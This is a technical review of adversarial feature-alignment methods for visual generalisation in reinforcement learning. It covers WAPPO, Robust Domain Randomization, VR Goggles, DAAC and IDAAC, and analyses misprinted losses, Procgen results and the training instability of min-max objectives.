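Wasserstein critics were originally designed to train image generators. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017) then used one to align source and target features in sentiment and image classification, and reported better results than earlier methods for learning invariant features. WAPPO applied the same approach to reinforcement learning.

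### One round of WAPPO

The two domains have to belong to the same block MDP family. The agent has a buffer of 5,000 target observations, unpaired and without rewards. Its encoder is the convolutional part of the IMPALA network, which the policy and value networks share. Training repeats these steps:

1. The current policy plays in the source domain and records observations, actions and rewards, as in ordinary PPO.
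2. The encoder computes features for a batch of source observations and for a random batch from the target buffer.
3. The Wasserstein critic takes a gradient step that raises its average output on the source features minus its average output on the target features. It then clips its weights. This happens five times, with new batches each time.
4. The encoder, the policy network and the value network take one step to reduce the combined loss.

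With $h$ as the encoder and $f$ as the Wasserstein critic, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WAPPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Conf}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Conf}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_s}[f(h(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t}[f(h(x))].$$

The PPO loss is the sum of the policy loss and the value network's squared error. It uses only source data, so the target images affect the agent only through the confusion loss. Ideally, the Wasserstein critic would converge before every agent update. Roy and Konidaris took the compromise of five steps from Arjovsky and colleagues. They used the standard Procgen settings for PPO without tuning them, and they don't report the value of $\lambda$.

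This differs from a Wasserstein GAN, in which the real images stay fixed and only the generated ones change. In WAPPO, both feature distributions come from the encoder, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{Conf}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_s}[\nabla_\theta f(h(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t}[\nabla_\theta f(h(x))].$$

For example, let the source feature be 2, the target feature 0 and $f(z)=z$. A step that reduces the loss lowers the source feature and raises the target feature. The policy is also learning to act on the source feature, and the PPO loss penalizes changes that hurt the policy.

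The source observations also change as the policy improves, while the target buffer stays the same. Roy and Konidaris do not specify which policy collected the buffer. If that policy acted at random, the buffer would contain many falling poles, whereas a skilled agent in the source domain sees mostly upright ones. The Wasserstein distance between the source and target features would then be positive even if the encoder recovered the hidden state perfectly, and reducing it to zero would require giving some falling poles the features of upright ones. *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (2025) studies a similar situation in imitation learning, where another policy collected a small set of unlabelled target observations. It derives an upper bound on the target loss from the source loss, an alignment loss and a term for how much the two observation models inherently differ.

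Another weakness is that the Wasserstein distance depends on the scale of the features. If the encoder divides all its features by ten, the distance falls to a tenth, but the features reveal the domain just as well, and the policy network can undo the change with larger weights. The Jensen-Shannon divergence would stay the same. WAPPO's loss has no term that fixes the scale, so a falling confusion loss does not prove that domain information is disappearing.

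### Two apparent misprints

In the preprint, the formula for the gradient of the confusion loss has the source distribution in both terms, so the terms would cancel and the penalty would have no effect. The formula above follows the conference version, which corrects this.

The pseudocode in both versions appears to have a sign error. The critic increases $f(\text{source}) - f(\text{target})$, as it should, but the encoder minimises the PPO loss plus $-f(\text{source}) + f(\text{target})$, the negative of the distance, which makes the distance larger. In the example with features 2 and 0, the source feature would rise above 2 and the target feature drop below 0.

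The encoder's sign in the pseudocode is probably an error in the write-up and not in the experiments, since the text describes the agent as minimising the distance and the plots show better alignment. The pseudocode also omits the weight clipping that the text describes. Anyone who implements WAPPO from it has to flip the sign and add the clipping.

### Robust Domain Randomization and VR Goggles

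Apart from plain PPO, Roy and Konidaris compared WAPPO with two methods for visual transfer. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, developed the first, Robust Domain Randomization (RDR). The agent learns the task with one appearance, while a function $\phi$ repaints each observation at random, for example by changing the background colour. The loss penalises any difference between the features before and after repainting:

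$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,\|h(s) - h(\phi(s))\|^2.$$

Slaoui and colleagues tested this on pole balancing with different background colours. An agent that learned the task only on white scored consistently well on the other colours, while one trained on random colours did worse when the range of colours was large. In a car-racing game with PPO, training on random colours failed, but the RDR agents learned to drive and coped with a wide range of backgrounds.

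RDR needs two images of the same state, which are easy to get when a program can repaint the frame. WAPPO's buffer has no such pairs. Roy and Konidaris nevertheless applied the RDR loss to source and target observations, although they point out themselves that it aligns the wrong states without paired data. For independently drawn features $z_s$ and $z_t$ with means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$, the average penalty is

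$$\mathbb{E}\|z_s - z_t\|^2 = \|\mu_s-\mu_t\|^2 + \text{Var}(z_s) + \text{Var}(z_t).$$

Matching the two distributions removes only the first term. To reduce the others, the encoder has to squeeze each domain's features towards a single point, which destroys information about the state. The PPO loss protects only the source features from this, not the target features. The comparison is therefore a poor test of RDR as originally designed.

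VR Goggles, a method from robotics, leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate network to translate target images into the style of the source domain. The agent then acts on the translated images. The original work came without code, so Roy and Konidaris wrote their own version, trained the translation network on 2,000 images from each domain, and used their PPO agent as the policy. The translation adds computation to every step in the target domain, whereas WAPPO needs its extra network only during training.

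### Results on Cartpole and Procgen

Roy and Konidaris tested first on Visual Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, and then on easy and hard versions of the 16 Procgen games, which they modified to remove differences in layout between domains. Each domain has one fixed set of colours and sprites, but the mazes, platforms or enemy positions still change with every episode. The domains therefore differ in appearance but share the same range of levels, so the scores are not comparable with results from the usual test on 200 training levels.

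Each trial used one source domain and one target domain. The table summarises the rewards in the target domain.

| Test | Trials | WAPPO's target reward |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Cartpole | 5 | Above PPO and RDR, below VR Goggles |
| Procgen, easy | 5 | Highest in 14 of 16 games; level with RDR in CoinRun and with PPO in Chaser |
| Procgen, hard | 3 | Highest in 12 of 16 games; level with PPO in Plunder, Chaser and Leaper; below PPO in Maze |

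VR Goggles probably performed best on Cartpole because the cart and pole fill much of the image and only the colours change. Its translation network minimises the average error over all pixels, so it can neglect a player character that covers only a few. Roy and Konidaris suggest this is why it did worse in Procgen, but they did not test the explanation.

Maze mainly tests whether the agent can find a path and has few visual differences between domains, so the confusion loss had little to remove. The lower score suggests that the loss interfered with learning the task. Chaser also varies little in appearance, and all the methods did about as well in the target domain as in the source.

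The consistency across games is good evidence that aligning features helps when the agent has images of the target. The size of the benefit is harder to judge, because the results appear only as training curves and the hard games had three trials each. WAPPO also earned more reward in the source domain in some games. Roy and Konidaris attribute this to the agent ignoring distracting details, but the extra loss may also regularise the network in a way unrelated to the target. Training with a buffer of images from a different, unrelated game could separate the two explanations.

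More importantly, the experiments do not compare WAPPO with plain gradient reversal. PPO does not use the target images, RDR has no adversary, and VR Goggles changes the images instead of the features. The experiments therefore cannot separate the benefit of the Wasserstein distance from that of adversarial alignment in general. An ordinary discriminator with the same encoder and the same 5,000 images might have done as well. Li and colleagues discuss WAPPO as closely related work, but their main comparisons with DARL do not include it, and their agents had no target images.

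The design also leaves out domains the agent has never seen. The encoder learns from target images which visual differences to suppress, and suppressing those may not help in a third domain that looks different. The experiments don't cover domains with different layouts, where matching the feature distributions could erase information the policy needs. On their project page, Roy and Konidaris list unseen domains, settings outside block MDPs, and physical robots as directions for future work.

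WAPPO has had little independent replication. Within days of the preprint, a programmer with the username toshikwa began a separate implementation, *WAPPO in PyTorch*, which Ecosyste.ms lists. It covers only Visual Cartpole, changes two settings, and shows the average of five trials as a graph. The Procgen results, which are the main evidence for the method, have no comparable check.

### Successors

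In *Invariance Through Latent Alignment*, Yoneda, Yang and colleagues (2021) align features only at deployment. The agent first learns its task in the source domain and stores a set of source features. In the target domain, they freeze the policy and train only the encoder until the new features match the stored ones. The source distribution is therefore fixed, as in a Wasserstein GAN, and the alignment cannot disturb what the policy has learned. They also collect the data in both domains with the same random policy. This avoids comparing a skilled agent's states with a beginner's, but a random policy may never reach some states a skilled agent needs to handle.

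They add a check on which states the encoder matches. Two networks learn from the stored source data. One predicts the next feature vector from the current one and the action, and the other infers the action from two successive feature vectors. The encoder has to produce target features for which both predictions hold. If it gave a falling pole the features of an upright one, the next frame's features would not fit the prediction. The check requires target frames in order and with recorded actions, whereas WAPPO requires neither.

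*Invariance Through Latent Alignment* tests its method on simulated control tasks with changes in colour, background and camera position. A later thesis that includes the method, *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024), reports that the method's advantage over data augmentation became large as the visual differences grew, but concludes that better ways to align features are still needed.

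More direct evidence on the choice of distance comes from Deng and Hanna (2026), in *BIFROST*, who train an encoder on paired data from two domains. They get the pairs by replaying the target's recorded actions in the source simulator. For each pair, a model predicts a distribution over the next feature vector, and the training brings the two predictions together. In a maze-navigation task with two different simulators, Deng and Hanna compared three ways of doing this, with ten seeds each:

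| Quantity to minimise | Return in the target domain, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1, with a Wasserstein critic | 0.251 ± 0.095 |
| Wasserstein-2, from a formula | 0.206 ± 0.136 |
| Squared difference between the means | 0.126 ± 0.110 |

Matching only the means was clearly worse, and Deng and Hanna suggest that the encoder encoded the domain in the variances, which that loss does not compare. They attribute Wasserstein-1's lead over Wasserstein-2, which averages squared distances, to a gradient that does not shrink as the distributions converge. But that lead is 0.045, and with ten seeds the standard error of the difference is about 0.053, so it could easily be chance. The Wasserstein-2 version needs no adversary, because the predictions are normal distributions and the distance between them has an exact formula.

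## Hiding how far an episode has progressed

Raileanu and Fergus's Invariant Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (IDAAC) hides when in an episode an observation occurred, rather than which domain it came from, as gradient reversal and WAPPO do. It trains a discriminator to predict which of two observations from the same episode came first, so it needs no level labels.

### Why the value network needs to recognise the level

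In the Procgen game Ninja, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The two levels with equivalent opening screens have the player, the bombs and the platform in corresponding places. One has a black background and takes a PPO agent 24 steps. The other has a blue background and takes 50. With a discount factor of 0.999, the opening screens are worth

$$10 \times 0.999^{24} = 9.76 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10 \times 0.999^{50} = 9.51.$$

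The best first move in both levels is to go right. But the screen doesn't show how much of the level lies ahead, so the value network can only predict both values correctly by recognising the level, for example from its background colour. If its features ignored the background, its best prediction for both screens would be 9.64, with an error of about 0.13 on each. Encoding the colour removes this error. If the policy shares the encoder, it also receives the colour and may start to act on it. Raileanu and Fergus call this the policy-value representation asymmetry.

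A difference of 0.25 is small compared with a reward of 10, but the difference can be much larger during training because values depend on how well the current policy plays. If the agent always finishes the short level but fails the long one half the time, the value of the long level's opening screen is only about 4.76.

Several of their measurements fit this account. A PPO agent trained on 200 levels predicted values that rose almost linearly over a Ninja episode, as the true values do, so its network must have encoded how many steps were left. The predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this trend. Agents trained on more levels also predicted more similar values for the opening screens of 200 training levels.

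Raileanu and Fergus also found that, in most games, PPO agents with a higher value loss had higher test scores. This is weaker evidence, because they varied the value loss by varying the number of training levels. More levels would make values harder to fit and improve test scores even if value gradients did not harm the policy.

### Predicting advantages instead of values

Separate networks for the policy and the value function are the obvious fix, but Raileanu and Fergus point out that agents with this design made no progress on many Procgen games in earlier experiments, even in training, because the policy's gradients alone provide too little signal to train an encoder. The policy network therefore needs another dense training signal.

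Their answer is Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), in which the policy network also predicts the advantage of the action taken. It maximises

$$J_{\text{DAAC}} = J_\pi + \alpha_s S_\pi - \alpha_a L_A,$$

where $J_\pi$ is PPO's clipped objective, $S_\pi$ is a bonus for keeping the actions random, and $L_A$ is the mean squared error of the advantage predictions. A separate value network supplies the targets $\hat{A}_t$, which are weighted sums of its one-step errors $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. The value network's own gradients never reach the policy's encoder. On Procgen, $\alpha_a$ is 0.25, and each batch gets one pass for the policy network and nine for the value network.

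Advantages depend less than values on the length of the level. Suppose the agent stands still for the first step in Ninja and then plays well. It reaches the goal one step later, so the advantage of standing still is $-0.001 \times 9.76 = -0.0098$ in the short level and −0.0095 in the long one. The difference between these advantages is a thousandth of the difference between the two levels' values.

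This does not hold for every action. If a move runs into a bomb and ends the episode with no reward, $Q$ is 0 and the advantage is $-V$, which is −9.76 in one level and −9.51 in the other. Training the encoder to predict advantages therefore still encourages it somewhat to recognise the level. Raileanu and Fergus illustrate their argument with the do-nothing action, and they say they lack a firm theoretical explanation for why predicting advantages helps.

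Their ablations do support the design. One variant kept the separate value network but had the policy network predict values instead of advantages. Another was ordinary PPO with an advantage output added to the shared network. With five seeds each, DAAC outperformed both on most of the 16 games, in training and in testing, and roughly matched them on CaveFlyer and Maze.

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds some outside evidence from the same comparison of PPO with DAAC. It measures the update dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which training on different observations changes a network's outputs. A high update dimension suggests that the network learns each observation separately. Early in training, DAAC's policy network had a much lower update dimension than PPO's in several games, including BigFish, Heist and Miner.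 DAAC's value network had a higher one than the other networks in every game. These results fit the idea that value gradients encourage memorisation, but the paper does not measure level information. Garcin and colleagues later measured it separately for policy and value features.

### The order discriminator

IDAAC adds an adversarial penalty to DAAC to remove information about how many steps remain in an episode from the agent's features. The reasoning is that when the screen shows only part of a level, a feature that reveals how many steps remain must reflect that level's length, so removing this information should also remove some information about the level.

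The discriminator $D$ takes the features $f_i$ and $f_j$ of two observations from one episode and outputs the probability that $i$ came before $j$. If $i$ did come first, the loss that teaches it the order is

$$L_D = -\ln D(f_i,f_j) - \ln\left(1 - D(f_j,f_i)\right).$$

The encoder trains on

$$L_E = -\tfrac12 \ln D(f_i,f_j) - \tfrac12 \ln\left(1 - D(f_i,f_j)\right),$$

which is lowest when the discriminator gives both orders a probability of ½. This is the maximum-uncertainty loss that Tzeng and colleagues used for domains, applied to order. $L_D$ updates only the discriminator and $L_E$ only the encoder. The policy network as a whole maximises $J_{\text{DAAC}} - \alpha_i L_E$. The value network has no such penalty, so it can go on recognising levels.

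The idea comes from *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations from Video* (Denton and Birodkar, 2017), which describes each frame with content features, which stay roughly constant through a clip, and pose features, which change. A discriminator sees the pose features of two frames and learns to tell whether they came from the same clip. The pose encoder learns to keep the discriminator uncertain, so the pose features hide which clip a frame came from. Raileanu and Fergus kept the form of the encoder's loss but changed what the discriminator has to detect.

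In one of the video experiments, the penalty removed something useful. The clips showed two bouncing handwritten digits, and the pose features lost all information about which digit was which, so the model couldn't match positions to digits. Denton and Birodkar had to give the digits different colours.

### A misprint in the discriminator's loss

The loss above is not quite the one in the paper. The printed equation has the same ordered pair in both terms:

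$$-\ln D(f_i,f_j) - \ln\left(1 - D(f_i,f_j)\right).$$

This loss is lowest when $D$ is ½, whichever observation came first, so a network cannot learn the order from it. A good discriminator might give the true order a probability of 0.8 and the reversed order 0.2. Its loss would be 0.45 under the intended formula and 1.83 under the printed one. A network that ignores its input and always outputs ½ has a loss of 1.39 under both, so it does better than the good discriminator under the printed formula.

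The printed loss is also twice $L_E$, so the discriminator and the encoder would be minimising the same quantity instead of competing. The encoder would get no gradient once the discriminator output ½ for every pair.

Denton and Birodkar's equation has the same error, which was probably copied from there. The caption to their model diagram describes what they intended, with one pair from the same clip and one from different clips. Raileanu and Fergus likewise describe a discriminator that learns which observation came first, and their experiments probably trained it with correct labels. The README for their code gives the commands for running IDAAC, DAAC and PPO but not the loss, so confirming this would require checking the source code. The average scores can't confirm it, because IDAAC would behave almost exactly like DAAC with the printed loss, and the two do score almost the same.

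### What the discriminator adds on Procgen

Raileanu and Fergus followed Procgen's easy protocol, with ten seeds for each method. The table gives scores as a percentage of PPO's, averaged over the 16 games. UCB-DrAC is a data augmentation method. Phasic policy gradient (PPG) has separate policy and value networks but regularly trains the policy's encoder to predict values as well.

| Method | Training levels | Full distribution of levels |
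|---|---|---|
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 ± 8.0 | 139.7 ± 8.3 |
| PPG | 144.5 ± 5.7 | 152.2 ± 5.8 |
| DAAC | 131.0 ± 6.1 | 162.3 ± 6.2 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 ± 5.9 | 163.7 ± 6.1 |

IDAAC's test score is 63.7 points above PPO's, and DAAC, which has no discriminator, is 62.3 points above PPO's. That leaves 1.4 points, or about 2% of the gain, for the adversarial term. Even that contribution is doubtful, because the standard error of the difference between the two methods is about 2.8 points.

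The scores for individual games are kinder to the discriminator. IDAAC's average is higher than DAAC's in 12 of the 16 games and lower in three. These are the test scores for half of them:

| Game | PPO | PPG | DAAC | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plunder | 5.2 ± 0.6 | 14.3 ± 2.0 | 20.7 ± 3.3 | 23.3 ± 1.4 |
| BigFish | 3.7 ± 1.3 | 11.2 ± 1.4 | 17.8 ± 1.4 | 18.5 ± 1.2 |
| Miner | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 7.4 ± 0.2 | 8.6 ± 0.9 | 9.5 ± 0.4 |
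| Climber | 5.6 ± 0.5 | 2.8 ± 0.4 | 7.8 ± 0.2 | 8.3 ± 0.4 |
| FruitBot | 26.2 ± 1.2 | 27.8 ± 0.6 | 28.6 ± 0.6 | 27.9 ± 0.5 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 ± 1.0 | 47.2 ± 1.6 | 36.4 ± 2.8 | 37.0 ± 2.3 |
| CaveFlyer | 5.1 ± 0.4 | 7.0 ± 0.4 | 4.6 ± 0.2 | 5.0 ± 0.6 |
| Maze | 5.5 ± 0.3 | 5.1 ± 0.3 | 5.5 ± 0.2 | 5.6 ± 0.3 |

These scores don't reproduce the published averages. Taking each game's score as a percentage of PPO's and averaging over all 16 games gives about 169 for DAAC and 176 for IDAAC. By these figures, the discriminator accounts for 7 of the 76 points IDAAC gains over PPO, a little under a tenth, and over 40% of those 7 points come from Plunder.

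The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, but it could come from different settings. Its appendix describes a single setting for all games, whereas *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022) states that the published DAAC results use a different setting for each game. The code supports both. If the per-game scores come from per-game tuning, IDAAC had an advantage over DAAC because it has one more setting to tune. The discriminator's share of the gain is therefore probably between zero and a tenth.

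The small effect is unsurprising because the penalty was weak. Raileanu and Fergus tried six values of $\alpha_i$ from 0.001 to 0.2, and 0.001 was the best overall. At this weight, the policy network's penalty is 0.0023 when the discriminator is 99% sure of the order and 0.0007 when it is guessing, while the bonus for random actions can reach 0.027. A weight below 0.001 might have done better, but they didn't try one.

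### Doubts about the rest of the gain

DAAC's lead over PPG depends on its settings. Moon and colleagues reran DAAC with ten seeds and one setting for all games, and it scored 136.7 ± 7.6, against 160.3 ± 6.3 for PPG. DAAC scored 5.6 in Plunder, compared with 20.7 in the original paper, and 4.4 in Miner, compared with 8.6. PPG scored 8.1 in Climber, where Raileanu and Fergus had measured 2.8. The Climber difference alone adds about 6 points to PPG's average, more than half of DAAC's original lead. Moon and colleagues did not rerun IDAAC.

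They also got better results with a shared encoder. They agree that value networks memorise, and that they memorise more with more training levels, but they address this by updating the value function less often and on more data. While the policy trains on each new batch, an extra loss keeps the value predictions where they were. Periodically, they train the value function on a large buffer of stored data while holding the policy in place. This method scored 184.5 ± 5.2, so value gradients in a shared encoder need not ruin generalisation, as long as the value function is kept from overfitting.

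Moon and colleagues then added their own discriminator, and the score rose to 202.2 ± 10.2. This discriminator judges whether an observation follows from the previous observation and the action taken, and the encoder learns to help it. To do so, the features have to keep information about what comes next. The larger gain therefore came from features that preserve a kind of order, although information about what comes next is not the same as information about progress through a whole episode.

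*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) continues the study of this asymmetry by examining what happens when levels with different values share a policy. Its Procgen experiments run one parallel copy of each of 200 fixed levels and represent the level with a learned embedding of 16 numbers. The returns it tabulates for all 16 games are from those training levels, so they can show whether level-specific values help learning but not whether they help in new levels.

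### Control tasks with video backgrounds

Raileanu and Fergus also tested DAAC and IDAAC on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up first, and catching a ball in a cup. A video of natural footage or synthetic shapes plays in the background and is chosen anew for each episode. The agents trained with 80% of the videos and were tested with the other 20%. Over ten seeds, both methods had higher test returns than PPO, PPG and UCB-DrAC. The paper shows these results only as curves and credits the two methods together, so it is hard to tell how much the discriminator itself contributed.

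The best penalty weight here was 0.1, a hundred times the weight on Procgen. The argument about level length can't explain this, because the episodes in these tasks all last the same number of steps. It may be because a video changes as it plays, so features that track it reveal the order of the frames, and the penalty discourages them. But the penalty also applies to features the agent needs. When the agent swings the pole up, the pole hangs down at the start and stands upright later, so its angle also reveals the order.

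### Levels can stay visible when the order is hidden

Raileanu and Fergus reason that features which hide the order of observations carry no information about the number of remaining steps and are therefore less specific to the level. The first inference is sound for an explicit countdown, because the discriminator could use the number of steps left to tell which of two observations came first.

The second step does not follow. Suppose each of the 200 training levels has its own constant background colour, and the encoder outputs only this colour. Two observations from the same episode then have identical features. Swapping them changes nothing, so no discriminator can do better than chance, and $L_E$ can reach its minimum. Yet the feature identifies the level perfectly, so $I(Z;L)$ is as high as it can be.

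A constant feature can reveal a level's length. If the encoder outputs "this level takes 24 steps" in every frame, the discriminator still learns nothing about the order of the frames, but a network can use the feature to value the opening screen. Similarly, Denton and Birodkar trained content features to stay constant within a clip and used them to identify the object in it.

Features can also reveal the order without revealing the level. If all levels have the same length, a feature vector containing only a step counter fully reveals the order while $I(Z;L)$ is 0. Hiding the order is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for hiding the level. It can still help when the same cue reveals both. Raileanu and Fergus point out that the background pattern in Ninja changes slightly as the player moves through a level. A penalty for revealing the order discourages the encoder from keeping those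 changes, but not from keeping the overall colour.

The IDAAC paper tested how much the features depend on the background. It took 1,000 observations from 20 training levels, made ten copies of each with different backgrounds, and measured how far the features moved. In Ninja, Jumper and Climber, the features of DAAC and IDAAC moved less than those of PPO and PPG. DAAC has no discriminator, so the reduction can't be attributed to the discriminator alone. Raw distances also depend on the scale of each network's features, and the appendix describes no correction for this. The action probabilities showed no significant difference between methods, but this measure is unreliable because some Procgen actions have the same effect. Training a probe to identify the level from frozen features would be a more direct test.

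An agent with memory can recognise the level even if no single observation identifies it. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, hid the walls and the goal in Maze and trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes. The agent could identify its maze by trying to move and noticing where it got stuck. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as a random policy on new ones.

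### When the right action depends on progress

Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that hiding the remaining steps will not help with every problem. They expect the largest gains where the agent sees only part of the environment, has to reach a goal, and faces episodes of different lengths, such as when it navigates different layouts.

Progress is often part of the state, though. Suppose an agent has to fetch a key and then open a door, and that it picks up the key halfway through each episode. It needs a feature for whether it has the key to know where to go next. But if the discriminator gets two random frames, there is a 50% chance that they come from different halves of the episode, in which case the key reveals their order. Guessing in the other cases brings its accuracy to 75%. The encoder can only reduce this to chance by hiding whether the agent has the key. A penalty weight of 0.001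 is unlikely to make it do so, since the loss in reward would be far larger, but a strong penalty might. The same problem arises for a robot that has to return before its battery runs out, or in any task with a deadline.

Heist, where the agent collects keys to open locks, is the closest Procgen game to this example. On new levels, IDAAC scored 3.5, compared with 2.5 for PPO and 3.3 for DAAC, so the weak penalty did no visible harm there. On training levels, it scored 4.5, compared with 7.1 for PPO and 5.2 for DAAC. Zisselman and colleagues count Heist and Maze among the games that invariance methods have largely failed to improve. Their agent, which explores whenever an ensemble of policies disagrees about the next move, did much better, solving 74% of new levels in Heist and 83% in Maze.

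## Instability when the policy changes its own training data

Training an encoder against a discriminator can cycle instead of converging, even on fixed data. An agent's data also change during training, because every policy update alters which states the agent visits. The cycling has a clear mathematical explanation, but the evidence for it comes from image generators and classifiers. Researchers have measured the effects of changing data in agents, but almost never in agents with an adversarial penalty.

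### A game that circles its solution

Suppose the encoder controls one number $x$, the difference in average brightness between the features of two domains. Let the Wasserstein critic be a straight line with slope $y$. Its estimate of the distance is then $xy$, which the encoder tries to lower and the Wasserstein critic tries to raise:

$$\min_x \max_y\ xy.$$

The solution is $x = y = 0$, where the brightness no longer reveals the domain. If both sides take a gradient step of size $h$ at the same time, the new values are $x - hy$ and $y + hx$. Their squared distance from the solution is

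$$(x-hy)^2 + (y+hx)^2 = (1+h^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With $h = 0.1$, every step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.005$, and 100 steps multiply it by 1.64. A smaller learning rate slows this growth but cannot stop it.

Starting from $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, the brightness gap is almost closed after 16 steps. By then the slope has grown to 1.08, so the gap reopens in the opposite direction. The slope then has to change sign to close it again. After 63 steps, the point $(x, y)$ is back near its starting direction but 37% farther from the origin.

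Gradient reversal is the simultaneous case, because one backward pass updates both networks. WAPPO alternates between them, which turns the outward spiral into a closed loop. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, analysed this game as the simplest possible generative adversarial network (GAN), with a generator that produces a single point. Their result implies that, with $n$ discriminator steps per generator step, the loop stays closed if $h\sqrt{n}$ is below 2. With $h = 0.1$ and WAPPO's five steps, $h\sqrt{n}$ is 0.22, so the extra steps alone would not make this game settle.

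Limiting the critic's slope, as the Wasserstein distance requires, does not guarantee convergence either if the critic takes a fixed number of steps per encoder update. The Wasserstein distance gives the encoder a useful signal when the domains are far apart, but it doesn't help the two networks settle once the domains are close. An ordinary discriminator can do better at that stage. Mescheder and colleagues cite a proof that standard GAN training converges near the solution if the distributions have smooth densities and the learning rate is small enough. The training can fail to converge when the data lie on low-dimensional surfaces, as images usually do.

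An agent's encoder is also trained on a task loss, which can keep useful features stable. But the task loss doesn't depend on features like background brightness, so it does little to stabilize the features that the penalty is supposed to remove.

### What a changing policy adds

*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways in which an agent's training data change even if the environment stays the same. As the policy improves, it reaches new states and changes the true value of the old ones. The value network also learns from targets that contain its own earlier estimates, so the targets change too. The new states directly affect a discriminator, as do changes in the features.

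As with WAPPO's target buffer, the discriminator may then detect a difference in skill instead of appearance, and this difference can grow during training. Suppose the features show only whether the pole is upright. At first, it is upright in half the frames of both domains, and no discriminator can beat chance. Once the agent keeps it upright in 90% of source frames, while the stored target frames stay at 50%, a discriminator that labels upright frames "source" and the rest "target" is right 70% of the time. The same thing can happen with several training levels if the agent masters some of them sooner.

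This follows from the objective, but Roy and Konidaris do not measure how much of the distance in their experiments comes from behaviour. One could check by rendering the same states in both visual styles and measuring how much of the distance remains.

The severity depends on where the discriminator's data come from:

| Data | How they change | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy frames from all domains, as in PPO | A new batch replaces the old one every round | The discriminator fits the latest behaviour and forgets what it learned earlier |
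| Replay buffer, as in DARL | With 100,000 stored steps, 1,000 new ones replace 1% | Many frames show behaviour the agent has abandoned |
| Fixed target buffer with new source frames, as in WAPPO | Only the source frames change | The difference in behaviour changes as the agent improves |

Batches can also shift because of how environments restart, even when the policy stays the same. If many parallel copies of an environment restart together and each batch covers only part of an episode, the data cycle through early, middle and late stages. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured how far an agent's accuracy on each stage fell below its peak. The average drop was 0.21 with simultaneous restarts and 0.015 with staggered ones. A discriminator trained on batches from simultaneous restarts would go through the same cycle, and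 staggering the restarts is an easy precaution.

Language models provide a cleaner test of whether the order of the data alone does harm. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) recorded the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run. They trained new copies of the starting model to imitate these answers, either in their original order or shuffled. In all six combinations of model and task, the original order caused more forgetting, measured as the average drop from the best success rate on each problem. For one model on programming tasks, the drop was 12.4 percentage points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled.

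Final accuracy was lower with the original order in only four of the six cases, because the models also learned more during training. Mixing earlier successes back in reduced forgetting in every case but lowered final accuracy in three. If the same holds for game agents, a replay buffer would help a discriminator remember old differences between levels without necessarily improving the policy.

### Harm that outlasts the changing data

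Igl and colleagues tested whether a network recovers once its training data stop changing. They trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes over a dataset, altering the data in one of three ways for the first 1,000 passes and using the original data for the rest.

| First 1,000 passes | Final training error (%) | Final test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17 | 14.8 |
| Wrong labels redrawn on every pass, gradually corrected | 0.19 | 16.8 |
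| Fixed wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20 | 19.2 |
| A few images at first, gradually more | 0.18 | 23.4 |

The damage barely shows in the training error. The proposed explanation is that the network reuses old features if they are good enough for the new data. In a follow-up experiment, the network replaced features that supported only about 30% accuracy on the final task, so they did little harm. Features that supported about 60% markedly lowered the final result.

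For agents, they proposed Iterated Relearning (ITER), which periodically trains a new network to imitate the current agent and then continues training the new one. They chose six Procgen games where PPO generalised to some extent but still had a clear gap between training and test scores, and trained on 500 levels of each. ITER improved the average test score. In Climber, it improved the test score without improving the training score, as the explanation predicts. However, training an identical network to imitate the original can improve test accuracy even with fixed data, so the gain may not come entirely from removing old features.

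An adversarial penalty could make this problem worse because it keeps changing the encoder's objective. It might also help by removing old features that reveal the level. Igl and colleagues tested neither possibility.

Later work looks mostly at loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning from new data. The failure in the table is different, because that network still fitted its training data almost perfectly. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents in rounds with 100 levels each. In a simple grid game, agents that kept their weights did worse on each new set of levels than agents that started again with random weights, although all the levels came from the same distribution. When they added levels instead of replacing them, keeping the weights helped in training but hurt performance on unseen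 levels.

Shrinking the weights while adding a little noise worked fairly consistently, as did pulling the weights towards their initial values. Resetting only the last layer failed. Adding a new trainable output layer and freezing the old one did worse than no remedy. These measurements come from agents, but the researchers imposed the changes by swapping levels, so they don't isolate the effect of a changing policy.

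In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three control tasks with noisy sensors or actions, using SAC, the algorithm DARL builds on. Plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training. Resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps made learning more robust to sensor noise in the two harder tasks. In the most difficult settings, diverging value estimates did more damage than gradual plasticity loss. Such divergence would matter for DARL because its encoder learns the task only through the value loss.

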